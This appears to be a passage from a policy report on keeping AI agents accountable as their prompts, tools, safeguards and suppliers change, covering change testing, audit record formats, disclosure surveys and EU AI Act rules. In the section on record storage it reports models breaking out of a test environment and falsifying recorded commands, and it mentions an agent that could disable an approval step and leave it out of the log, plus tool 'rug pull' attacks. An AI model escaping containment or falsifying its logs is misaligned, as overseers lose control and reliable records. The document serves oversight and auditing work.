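Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised waiting periods and gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable. Gradual release limits how many people a fault can harm, but it works best for detecting common faults. If 1% of users get a new version and the fault appears in one of every 1,000 of their sessions, only one in 100,000 sessions across all users will show it. Without a record of who had which version, the developer will also get the same confusing mixture of complaints.

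Testing everything after every change is expensive, so a company might choose tests according to the kind of change. Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) distinguishes changes to the model, the system around it, its safeguards and the people responsible for it. The table adds a suggested test for each.

| What changes | Example | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces it | All quality and safety tests |
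| Tools or instructions | A refund tool gets a new description | Tasks that use this tool or similar ones, plus a random sample of others |
| Safeguards | The limit for refunds without approval rises from $50 to $500 | Attempts to get improper refunds up to the new limit |
| People | Two reviewers replace five | Known errors mixed into the reviewers' normal work |

Reid and colleagues recommend the last test and suggest comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. The scheme can fail if someone misclassifies a change. Most people would have classified Anthropic's word limits as a minor style change and would not have rerun the coding tests.

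A company also has to know that something has changed. It can keep an inventory of every tool, with its description and permissions, and have a program compare the saved descriptions with the current ones each day. This check would have caught the new description of the train ticket tool in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It would not catch a change to a server's code if the owner left the description alone. In an attack called a rug pull, the owner deliberately alters a tool after a customer has checked it and decided to trust it.

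Gertler and colleagues proposed a common format for such records in October 2026. It has separate entries for eight parts of a scaffold:

- planning and control of the loop
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- sandboxing, meaning technical limits on what the agent can reach
- permissions
- checks and logs
- the software that handles retries, time limits and interruptions

Sandboxing and permissions have separate entries because either can fail while the other works. Even if a sandbox correctly confines an agent to one folder, the agent can still delete everything in that folder.

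The format records what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any important changes during the run, and the final configuration and outcome. For each change, it gives the old and new values, who asked for it, who authorized it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. An auditor could then tell whether the agent in an incident was still the one the company had approved. Gertler and colleagues found from public documentation that Claude Code did not produce the three records for individual runs, although an auditor could reconstruct part of them from logs.

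They acknowledge that an agent that can switch off an approval step might also be able to omit that change from the record. They therefore want the records stored where the agent can't edit them and compared with independent observations of the configuration. Secure storage isn't enough if the original entry is false. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, they shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran. Outside investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

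Gertler and colleagues based the eight parts mainly on coding agents. Suppliers may not want to reveal designs they consider trade secrets. The format also just describes an agent, so someone still has to decide which differences matter and test them.

### What developers disclose

Buyers could rely partly on developers' own tests if developers published them. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025, including eight safety items for each, such as sandboxing and outside testing. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety items. They found no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and only four of the 30 had a safety report on the agent itself rather than its model.

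These figures measure disclosure rather than safety, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. A company may run thorough tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The survey is almost a year old, so some of the gaps may have closed.

Good disclosure at release doesn't cover later changes. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight items, but a buyer who had read everything available would have learned nothing about the three changes that caused its quality problems, which began about two months after the survey's cutoff.

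Staufer and colleagues also found that control over an agent is usually divided. One company may supply the model, another the software for building agents, and a third the instructions. Twenty of the 30 agents supported MCP, and all the developers had limited control over what happened when their agents used outside tools.

### When the law requires a new assessment

The EU AI Act sets a test for when an approval stops being valid. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Schnurr explains that a later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned for in the assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.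 If a different company made the change, that company takes over the provider's duties.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them and came into force on July 27, 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The duties won't cover many agents, probably including the shop's refund agent.

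EU guidance on product rules lets a provider skip retesting anything a modification didn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor and an unchanged control panel. It is riskier for an agent, because an instruction about answer length can affect code quality.

Providers can avoid some new assessments by describing future changes in the first one. If a recruitment system's assessment covers replacing the model with a newer version and limits how far accuracy may fall for any group of applicants, a replacement within those limits may not count as a substantial modification. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A very broad one would rarely expire but would give less assurance about the system in use.

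The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical software. A manufacturer can submit a plan that lists intended changes and explains how it will test each one. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Many small updates could together amount to a substantial modification even if none does alone. Schnurr suggests that regulators might check for this periodically, but warns that doing so would mean extra work for companies. He generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach, were among the companies that provided support or input for the project his paper belongs to. His concern is still reasonable, since a company that needs a new assessment for every update may delay corrections that would make its system safer.

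### Tools that belong to other companies

Both approaches work best when one company controls the changes. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another, from a different supplier, monitors patients afterward. The second system sounds an alarm sooner for patients whom the first has rated high-risk. If the first supplier recalibrates its ratings under a plan it declared in advance, the approval of its system probably remains valid. But the second system's alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed that system.

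An agent with outside tools has the same problem with each of them. Suppose a recruitment agent uses another company's service to check degrees. The service used to return "unknown" for foreign degrees it couldn't verify, but its owner changes this to "not found", and the agent begins to rank those applicants lower. The owner may have had a good reason for the change, but it has made the ranking unfair, and the agent's provider, which has changed nothing, may not notice.

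It isn't clear that this would count as a modification of the recruitment agent. The Act requires suppliers of tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. But Schnurr finds that it largely doesn't address how companies should tell one another about changes. A large data company might well sign such an agreement, but the owner of a free MCP server probably wouldn't.

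General-purpose agents fit the Act's test even less well. They usually have no initial assessment for a particular high-risk use, so there is nothing to compare a change with. An office assistant with access to email and personnel files might start comparing job applicants as part of a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment.

Reid and colleagues describe joint testing as one option when several organizations run agents in a shared environment, because none of them can evaluate the whole system alone. Joint testing requires an agreement between the organizations. A company without one can test against simulated versions of the other agents, but the results depend on how well it guesses their behavior.

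A provider can't list in advance every change that outsiders will make, but it can plan its response. The recruitment agent's provider could send the degree service 20 queries with known answers every morning, including some about foreign degrees, and suspend its use of the service if any answer changed. An assessment could cover this procedure and test whether it works. The plan would also have to cover any suspension, perhaps by having a person check the degrees.
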